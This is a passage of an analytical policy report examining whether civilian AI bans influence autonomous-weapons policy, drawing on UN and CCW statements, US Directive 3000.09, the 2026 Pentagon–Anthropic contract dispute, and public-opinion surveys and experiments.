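The growth from 42 to 76 in a year overstates how many governments changed their minds. The 42 countries signed a single statement, while the 76 come from several statements made over a year. Some countries were also listed through their regional group. The African parties to the CCW made joint statements in March and September 2026, and the March one probably accounts for many of the 26 additions. A group statement commits each member on paper, including those whose own diplomats have never spoken on the subject.

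The timing of these endorsements is also a problem, because the governments endorsed versions of the text that were under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the expert group's last round of deletions. Several of them have since said that the weaker report is still good enough to start from, while others haven't said whether it is.

Automated Decision Research also reports that 130 states, about two-thirds of the UN's members, have at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument. That count is cumulative since the monitoring began, and some of the statements are presumably years old. Some of the 76 states that want to negotiate are not among the 130, because they have never said that the result should be binding.

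The preparatory meeting in September 2026 allows a rough comparison with the EU on this harder measure. According to the United Nations transcript, 26 parties spoke about autonomous weapons, and 12 of them plainly asked for a mandate to negotiate. The 12 were two of the six EU members that spoke, Austria and Ireland, and ten of the 20 other parties: Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Panama, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland.

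France was a borderline case. Its delegate said the new mandate could be one for negotiations, but that France would work towards whatever could win consensus. Counting France as a yes puts the EU members at three in six, the same proportion as the other states. Germany, Italy and Spain praised the report and left the next step open.

This is a small sample of governments that chose to speak, and some had already given their views the day before. It can't prove that civilian bans have no influence, but it doesn't suggest that the EU, which has the best-known civilian bans, was leading the push for negotiations. Some of the EU's largest members were among the more cautious speakers.

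### The reasons governments gave

None of the 26 governments, and none of the observers who spoke after them, mentioned a civilian AI ban, either as a model for a weapons treaty or as a warning against one. This was only one meeting, held to discuss a mandate, so delegates had no particular need to bring up domestic law. But a government that saw the AI Act as a precedent could have said so briefly.

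Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. He also claimed that such weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harm done in war. He added that human control was important, but that each state should decide what form it takes.

Later in the meeting he made almost the same argument about explosive weapons in populated areas, which need no AI, again saying that Russia thought the existing rules sufficient. Russia's resistance to a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore looks like part of a general resistance to new humanitarian law, which a European ban on social scoring seems unlikely to change.

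Russia has voted against the Assembly's resolutions since the first one, partly over which body should be in charge of the talks. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) records its delegate telling the First Committee that the text pursued "an unacceptable goal". A vote against a resolution can thus express a preference for the CCW, where Russia has a veto, as well as a view about the weapons.

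The United States took a more cooperative line than its votes might suggest. Its delegate praised the agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon and on the need for human judgement, and wanted the group to keep clarifying how existing law applies. This work would continue for several years, with more sessions than before and perhaps subgroups for particular legal and technical questions. States could also voluntarily tell each other how they carry out their obligations. The delegate even spoke of what developing "an instrument" would require, but the proposal included no commitment to new rules.

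India's reasons are the most interesting for the transfer claim. Its delegate said that a future framework should not hold back legitimate research or the peaceful use of new technologies, and that states should avoid "stigmatization of emerging technologies". India thus saw a connection between civilian and military AI, but in the opposite direction from the transfer claim, since it worried that rules on weapons would give civilian technology a bad name.

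If many governments think like this, linking the two kinds of ban could backfire. A country that hopes to build an AI industry might oppose a weapons treaty because it expects prohibitions to spread, which most supporters of the transfer claim see as the appeal.

China said very little. It supports developing rules for new technologies within the CCW, and it hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. Both positions are compatible with a treaty, guidelines or several more years of meetings. In 2025, China abstained on the resolution as a whole and on its paragraphs about negotiations and binding law, which left its position open.

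Supporters of a treaty argued mostly that it was urgent and that the talks had already gone on long enough. Austria's delegate said that technology was moving too fast for more discussion, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. South Africa's delegate said that after more than a decade of talks, anything less than a clear negotiating mandate would be hard to justify, and that the worsening security situation was a reason to negotiate now. The Red Cross told delegates that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", so there was no point in renewing it.

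France was more interested in the remaining technical work. Its delegate listed subjects the report had left out, such as how to review a weapon after someone modifies it and how far a system may change the limits of its own mission. Norway pointed out that the report still recognised the need to reduce bias, a provision that survived the final night of bargaining in September. Bias is also a central concern of civilian AI law, but Norway's delegate didn't draw the comparison.

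Austria's argument about different national interpretations was probably the closest anyone came to the reasoning behind the AI Act, which set one body of rules in place of a possible patchwork of national laws. But it is a general argument for harmonising rules, and a state could make it without having banned anything.

This evidence fits the exclusion explanation, in which nobody brings the civilian norm into the weapons talks. It fits the irrelevance explanation nearly as well, since diplomats who thought civilian bans had no bearing on security would also leave them out. We therefore can't tell from the diplomats' silence which explanation is right. Their silence is evidence against the idea that governments are knowingly using their civilian bans as a precedent, but a ban could still influence officials or voters without a diplomat ever citing it.

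### What a yes vote costs

General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind the states that vote for them, so a government can support one and still buy autonomous drones.

Many governments have no autonomous weapons to give up, so even a binding treaty would require little of them. Their votes are sincere, but they are poor evidence of whether states will accept limits on AI that matters to their own security. Evidence for the transfer claim has to come from states that would give something up under a treaty.

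Opinion does seem more divided among the governments that take the most interest. Automated Decision Research looked at the 26 countries that spoke most often at the expert group's March 2026 session. Thirteen supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. On the team's general list, two-thirds of all UN members support one, well above the half found here. However, speaking often is only a crude sign of having a stake in the outcome. Austria, which has no major arms programme at issue, spoke more often than any country except Russia.

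Singapore's delegate told the preparatory meeting that many governments regard a binding instrument as the gold standard, but that it would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed outside it. Supporters of a treaty can reply that the rules might still put pressure on outsiders. But Singapore was right that counting countries is a bad way to measure how much military power a treaty would restrain.

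The votes support one part of the veto explanation. A large majority said it wanted negotiations, and a few states stopped them. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the watered-down November decision to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel, all three of which had voted no in October. Under the other part of the explanation, states with civilian bans should have supported limits more often than other states where a majority can decide, but they did not do so on negotiations.

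The veto may also have made the majority look more eager for a treaty than it is. A government unsure about giving up autonomous weapons can vote for negotiations in New York, please its voters and the campaigners, and count on Russia or the United States to block a treaty in Geneva. Britain, for example, voted in 2025 for the paragraph on future negotiations. At the preparatory meeting ten months later, when a new mandate was under discussion, its delegate asked only for a mandate that would build on the report and "command broad support".

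## Conduct: autonomous weapons in use, military policy and suppliers' limits

What armed forces buy, use and refuse is better evidence of the limits they will accept than a UN vote is, though it is harder to observe.

### Weapons in use

The main thing to establish about any drone attack is whether a person or software chose the target. In many drones, software only steers towards a target that a person has picked, but in a few it searches an area and picks the target itself. Only the second kind clearly fits the description of autonomous weapons that the CCW's expert group gave in September 2026.

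Armed drones that can strike independently have probably seen some combat, but not much. According to ABC News, activists said in November 2026 that such drones had appeared in some conflict zones but had not been widely deployed. Campaigners for a treaty have no motive to play down the danger, so their claim that use is limited is fairly credible.

The best-documented use of autonomy in the Russia-Ukraine war is terminal guidance. A Ukrainian pilot flies a small drone by video link and marks a vehicle on the screen. If Russian jamming cuts the link, software steers the drone over the last stretch to the target. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at a Washington institute, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of such attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. She treated full autonomy as a goal Ukraine had not yet reached.

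On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bombers with drones it had smuggled close to their bases. The SBU said pilots flew the drones, but that some drones lost their signal and used AI to finish the mission along a planned route. By this account, people had chosen the target aircraft beforehand, so the software did not select them. The footage the SBU released shows drones reaching bombers, but not whether a pilot or software was steering.

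The strongest claim about Russia is that its V2U drone can search for and select targets by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon. Ukraine's military intelligence agency made this claim in June 2025 and described the computer it had found on board. But Ukraine is at war with Russia, and a powerful computer is evidence of what the drone might be able to do, not that it chose its own target in any particular attack.

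An earlier case from Libya has a similar weakness. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, in 2020 and that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Many newspapers took this to be the first time a machine had hunted people on its own. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating autonomously, and the manufacturer denied that the weapon attacked without an operator's decision.

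Some military AI systems only recommend targets. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* in 2024 that a system called Lavender had listed thousands of suspected militants in Gaza, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. A person who approves names that quickly may not be exercising much judgement. But a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender, because a person approved the names and other weapons carried out the strikes.

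This record can both miss real uses of autonomous weapons and include false ones, because armies classify how their weapons work, manufacturers exaggerate what their products can do, and each side in a war has reasons to accuse the other. Wreckage rarely shows whether a pilot or software chose the target, since the drone looks much the same either way. Unnoticed cases could easily outnumber reported ones.

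The available evidence from Ukraine suggests why armies want autonomy. Jamming defeats drones that need a remote pilot, so software that can fly them without one becomes more valuable as jamming improves. However, neither Russia nor Ukraine is subject to the EU's civilian AI bans, so their conduct cannot show whether such bans restrain an army.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule requires designers to let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

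The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets.

Most of the other rules depend on whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets after someone activates it, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model are not.

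An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again from three before the armed forces can field it. The examples below apply these rules to some typical weapons:

| Weapon | Category | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that can only attack a tank formation picked by its operator | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| Loitering munition that searches for any tank of a given model | Autonomous | Needed twice |
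| Munition that can work in either way | Autonomous | Needed twice |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous, but exempt as a defence against objects | Not needed |
| Sentry gun that selects and fires at people | Autonomous | Needed twice |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | Not needed |

Before development, the officials must check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target. The weapon must be able to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request further instructions from an operator. Lawyers must also do a preliminary review.

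Before the military fields a weapon, the officials need test results from realistic conditions, including an enemy trying to fool it. They must also confirm that its operators are adequately trained and can understand its controls. The lawyers must then complete their review.

These are substantial requirements, and an official who took them seriously could stop a bad weapon, but they do not rule out any weapon in advance. When the Pentagon issued the current version, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Even the sentry gun in the table could go ahead if the three officials approved it.

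The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The directive's separate rules on testing and the law of war still apply. But an army is most likely to claim an urgent need during a war, when the review would matter most.

### The words the United States refused in Geneva

The directive also changes how to interpret the American position in Geneva, where the delegation asked the expert group in September 2026 to delete the passage requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

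The Pentagon already imposes most of that passage's requirements on itself. Under the directive, relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology in a weapon. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, include "traceable" and "reliable". The word "predictable" is missing, but tests must give confidence that weapons will "function as anticipated". The principles also commit the department to reducing unintended bias, while the delegation wanted the Geneva text to address bias only where it made attacks on civilians more likely. The directive covers design and development, which the delegation wanted left out of the international text.

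This makes it unlikely that the United States opposed the words because armies could not work with them. It seems to have been willing to follow the standards as long as it wrote and interpreted them and could change them. That record is slightly more encouraging for the transfer claim than the Geneva talks alone, because standards familiar from civilian regulation did enter military policy. But they are engineering standards and do not prohibit anything, and the department adopted its ethical principles in 2020, before the EU proposed its bans.

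### A policy under revision

The directive may soon change. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Previously, the Pentagon chose when to revise it. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also noted, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

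A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a rushed revision. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

Others wanted the definitions changed. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends modest corrections because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS goes further and proposes treating the whole chain of software that finds and attacks a target as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring more targeting software under review, but it might also make the boundaries of a weapon system harder to find, a difficulty Aurel Sari raised about the Geneva wording.

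The Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons while it revises the rules. On 30 September 2026, less than four weeks after the expert group adopted its report in Geneva, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

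A new command gives part of the armed forces a budget and careers that depend on autonomy, so the command would probably lobby against a ban. Its creation does not prove that the United States will use weapons without human control, since most military drones have remote pilots.

### The French alternative

France, unlike the United States, rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons outright. Its government has said it will not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine that acts fully autonomously and escapes all human control. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee said France should give up such weapons but could, under conditions, develop weapons with some autonomous functions.

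The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the committee defined a fully autonomous weapon narrowly, as roughly one that can change its own rules of operation and act outside any framework set by a commander. A drone that selects its own targets within a commander's limits could still be permitted. Few commanders would want a weapon that changes its own mission, so France gave up little by renouncing such weapons.

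If the veto explanation is right, most states with civilian AI bans would limit their own forces even without a treaty. France, where the EU AI Act's bans apply, does limit its forces in its stated policy, but that policy came before the bans, so they cannot have been the reason for it. Better evidence would be a European government that tightened its weapons policy after 2025 and gave the civilian bans as a reason.

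### Are existing rules enough?

Armed forces that oppose a treaty argue that existing rules already constrain them, because the law of war applies to every soldier and weapon, and internal rules add tests, training and legal reviews. A Pentagon spokesperson, quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), said Directive 3000.09 was meant to ensure that the department could field autonomous weapons "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law".

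This argument has some merit, because the directive is much more specific than the text that states agreed on in Geneva, and it applies before a weapon exists. A careful army with good internal rules might cause less harm than a careless one that had signed a vague treaty.

The public cannot tell how many weapons have gone through the senior review or whether the review has ever stopped one. The same spokesperson would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and three years later DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applied the directive.

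The government can also change or drop an internal rule whenever it wants. President Trump ordered the directive revised in the same memorandum that replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI in security agencies, including their list of prohibited uses. A rival also cannot rely on an American policy that it cannot inspect, so the policy gives Russia or China little reason to show restraint in return.

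### Anthropic's two limits

The most direct conflict over a civilian supplier's limits on a security customer was the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The best account of the facts is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out what both sides had put on record.

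American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for defence work were looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They had always forbidden lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it had no access to the models after delivery and could not see what the military asked them.

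For more than a year the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That changed in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

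Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address, so requiring uses to be lawful was not a sufficient safeguard. The company also said giving up the limits would contradict its values.

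The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the Department of War, the administration's name for the defence department, "beyond what is in the law". He also said Anthropic had wanted the military to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. Hegseth said the company was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

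The two sides were closer on how Claude would be used than this language suggests. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. They could not agree on whether a company could put a limit in the contract that went beyond the law.

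On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk, a status meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use an emergency law to make it provide Claude without limits.

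Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and said, "I think we are very close here."

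### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had designated it under two different statutes.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Statute behind the designation | A 2010 law on military computer systems | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
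| Early ruling | Suspended the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Latest known step | The judge granted a permanent injunction | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found no evidence that the company could sabotage a model after delivery. The government had weakened its own case by threatening to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and by continuing to discuss work with the company's newer model, Mythos.

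The appeals court in Washington deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April it balanced financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defence secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

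At the hearing in Washington in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Anthropic's model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They saw this as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust Anthropic. Anthropic had made the same point itself, and Amodei saw it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons.

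The Washington case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon had already planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Even a complete victory in court would not bring that work back. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with a move.

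The two courts decided whether the government could lawfully punish a company for insisting on limits on autonomous weapons, not whether an army should accept such limits.

### What the dispute shows about the transfer claim

Anthropic's two restrictions applied by contract to the Pentagon, which is usually exempt from such limits, so the exclusion explanation does not fit. When the restrictions conflicted with a new policy, the Pentagon rejected them and tried to punish Anthropic as a warning to other suppliers. This supports the irrelevance explanation. The Pentagon wanted to keep the option of doing what the restrictions forbade, even though it said it had no plans to do so.

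But security agencies had earlier worked under the same two limits for more than a year, including most of Hegseth's first year in office, apparently without harm to their work. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over the limits, it had received only positive feedback from government customers.

It also matters who sets the limit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company can criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a vendor supplying an essential system while keeping control over lawful uses of it. Someone with that view could still accept the same limit if Congress enacted it. European governments may have reasoned similarly when they exempted their intelligence services from the EU's AI bans.

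The dispute is a weak test of the transfer claim because a company's terms of service are not an enacted prohibition, and the United States has no national list of banned civilian uses of AI like the EU's. It shows how one administration treated a private limit, but not what a state would do after its own legislature had banned some uses of AI and its officials had become used to enforcing the ban.

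Opinion in the American security establishment was also more divided than Hegseth's statements suggested. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials filed briefs in Washington supporting Anthropic, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They may have cared more about how the government treated a supplier than about autonomous weapons.

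### What other companies accepted

Google's limits once went further than Anthropic's. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on software to analyse military drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted both promises on 4 February 2025. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained that there was a global competition for AI leadership, and that democracies should lead and work with companies to support national security.

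The EU's first AI bans had taken effect two days earlier. The timing was probably a coincidence, but it shows that a company can come under new civilian prohibitions and drop a voluntary military one in the same week.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but bars it from using them to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, that clause may exclude very little.

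OpenAI pointed to two further safeguards. The contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later, looser directive should not weaken it. OpenAI also provides its models only through the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is a practical barrier, but it would not stop a cloud model from choosing targets for a drone with a data link. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the business, dismissed OpenAI's safety arrangements as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

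The public knows little about what the other companies agreed to. The news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, which Biddle (2026) used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Employees have sometimes been more cautious than their employers. A group of OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

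Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. As long as that is true, a company that insists on a limit loses the contract and the military gets a similar model elsewhere. Anthropic's limits could have held only if its main rivals had insisted on them too, or if a law had bound all the companies.

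## Surveys and experiments: whether opposition survives a security argument

Civilian AI bans could influence security policy through voters as well as officials. If people who are used to bans on some AI came to expect one on autonomous weapons too, a government that refused would lose public support. But this pressure would last only if people still opposed the weapons after hearing that a rival was building them.

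Polls taken without that argument show a lot of opposition. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), sponsored by Stop Killer Robots, covers 20,505 adults in 28 countries. On average, 61 percent opposed using such weapons, 21 percent supported it and 17 percent had no opinion. Ipsos finished the interviews in January 2021, three months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so the European bans cannot have caused this opposition.

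A more recent poll by the survey company Dynata and another campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, produced a much higher number. According to Løvold, 94 percent of British respondents in October 2026 supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons, and support was similarly strong in France and Germany. Løvold's article does not give the sample size or the full question.

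In the Ipsos survey, only 56 percent of British and 47 percent of French respondents opposed the weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Opposition may have grown since then, but the surveys asked different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. Someone who wants the British army to have AI weapons under strict rules can support a treaty that controls their use, but would not tell Ipsos that they oppose the weapons.

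### How wording moves the result

Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, pollsters asked Americans about autonomous weapons in several ways. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, included two questions put to the same 2,200 adults in March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. ITIF's *2026 AI public opinion memo* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,976 adults. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* describes two more questions, which Gallup asked in 2025.

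| Question | Favour restraint | Favour the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Should decisions about lethal force involve meaningful human judgment? (ARI) | 75% | 11% |
| Should AI weapons ever decide on their own to take a life in war? (ARI) | 57% | 29% |
| Should the US only research AI-controlled weapons, or deploy them too? (ITIF) | 49% | 21% |
| Should the US develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? (Vigers and Lall) | 48% | 39% |
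| Should it develop them if other nations do so first? (Vigers and Lall) | 32% | 53% |

The two ARI questions ask almost the same thing, yet support for restraint is 18 points lower on the second. Few people would reject "meaningful human judgment", and survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they read. The second question contains the word "ever", which prompts people to think of exceptions. ITIF's poll offered a compromise, research without deployment, and half the respondents chose it. A yes-or-no question would have forced them to pick a side.

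Three-quarters of Americans want humans to make these decisions, but most want the United States to build the weapons if its rivals do, so campaigners and generals can both truthfully claim public support.

### Rivals and soldiers' lives

Mentioning other nations produced the largest change in the table. Support for developing the weapons rose by 14 points, and opposition fell by a third. In the survey of 3,128 adults, the share who "strongly" supported them roughly doubled, to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

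Gallup seems to have asked everyone both questions, and people can take a follow-up question as an invitation to reconsider. An experiment avoids this problem by giving different information to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, ran an early experiment of this kind with American respondents. Some read that autonomous weapons would protect American troops, some that they were more effective than other weapons, and others that they were not. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) reports that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, but it gives no percentages for the separate groups. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz also told a student audience that people's moral qualms went away once adversaries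 were already developing and deploying the technology.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed the weapons, argued in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that the experiment was loaded because Horowitz gave people reasons to like the weapons but did not mention civilian deaths or malfunctions. Among respondents who got no added information, 48 percent were opposed and 38 percent in favour. Carpenter also noted that 50 percent remained opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. That is higher than the 48 percent, so the two figures probably come from different questions.

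Horowitz replied that he wanted to know how firm the opposition was, and that political leaders would make exactly these arguments. (Carpenter's next experiment, with Kevin Young in 2018, was about the influence of science fiction, so it didn't settle the dispute.)

Horowitz's approach is more useful for the transfer claim, because a government resisting a ban will certainly talk about its soldiers and its rivals. But Carpenter has a point about the size of the effect, since campaigners would respond in a real debate, and opinion would probably move less than when people hear only one side.

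*AI on the Battlefield?*, a newer experiment, asked 2,500 Americans about both lethal autonomous weapons and international limits on military AI. The researchers told some respondents that rivals or allies were already developing the weapons. This raised support for the weapons, as in Horowitz's work, but did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

These two results are compatible. A person can want the United States to match China's weapons and also want a treaty under which neither country has them. The security argument weakens support for one country giving up a weapon on its own, but it may have little effect on support for a treaty that binds both. This is the most encouraging finding for anyone hoping to ban AI that governments value for their security. It would be stronger with evidence that people still want the treaty after hearing that a rival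 might cheat.

Some opposition may also be hard to shift. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) reports two surveys in which many Americans held moral convictions about autonomous weapons, although some people's views depended on results, especially whether the weapons protected civilians. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) describes an experiment on several types of weapon, in which Americans remained averse to particular types even when other features of a strike varied. If autonomous weapons acquired a similar stigma, arguments about their usefulness would have less effect.

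### Accuracy moved people more than dignity

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022. Respondents read a story about a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria, then chose whether its commander should attack a suspected training camp with a drone flown by a pilot or one that picks its own targets.

When the story gave no figures for the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. The study's odds ratios imply that this share rose to about 13 percent among people who read that the two drones' risks were equal, and to about 61 percent among those who read that the piloted drone was somewhat more likely to make that mistake. Describing the piloted drone as much more likely to make it raised the share only slightly further.

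Opinion moved from a large majority against the weapon to a majority for it after one piece of information about accuracy. That information concerned civilians on the other side, so it was not strictly a security argument. But an army could use it to resist a ban, and the argument would get stronger as the technology improved.

This is not what people's stated reasons would suggest. Among opponents in the Ipsos survey, 66 percent said that letting machines kill crossed a moral line, while 42 percent worried about technical failure. But when Rosendorf and his co-authors asked a separate group of 300 Americans to estimate the risks, the respondents put the chance of hitting the wrong target at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. Some of what looks like moral opposition may therefore be a belief that machines make more mistakes. That belief doesn't explain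 all of it, since people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone.

Dignity had a weaker influence. People who cared more about it were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many set the concern aside when that drone was more accurate. In another survey, 71 percent of 1,037 Americans saw no difference in dignity between the two kinds of strike. This is a problem for one version of the transfer claim, because people seem to give accuracy in war more weight than the arguments from rights and dignity behind Europe's civilian bans.

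The finding about accuracy also holds outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later experiment by the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, though some may have been reluctant to criticise military technology.

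### Whether views of civilian AI carry over

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether attitudes to civilian AI carry over to military AI. Its January 2026 survey asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

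The autonomous defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain. In the Ipsos survey five years earlier, 68 percent of Germans and 66 percent of Spaniards had opposed lethal autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine may have changed some opinions, but the phrases "defense system" and "enemy units" also make the weapon sound more acceptable.

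People who thought AI was good for society were much more willing to accept its military uses. Each extra point of perceived benefit went with 0.45 points more support, and perceived benefit predicted support better than attitudes to military force did. The transfer claim depends on some connection of this kind, because a civilian ban could hardly influence people who saw civilian and military AI as entirely separate.

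The details support the claim less well. Jungherr and his co-authors had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military uses, but those people were slightly more supportive. They may think a powerful technology is too dangerous to leave to rivals, or they may regard AI as important in war as elsewhere. Some respondents also choose high numbers whatever the question, which would produce the same pattern. The survey can't separate these explanations because it measured everything at once.

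This means civilian bans could backfire. A ban on social scoring might reassure people that governments have AI under control. If they then thought better of AI in general, they might become more willing to let the army use it.

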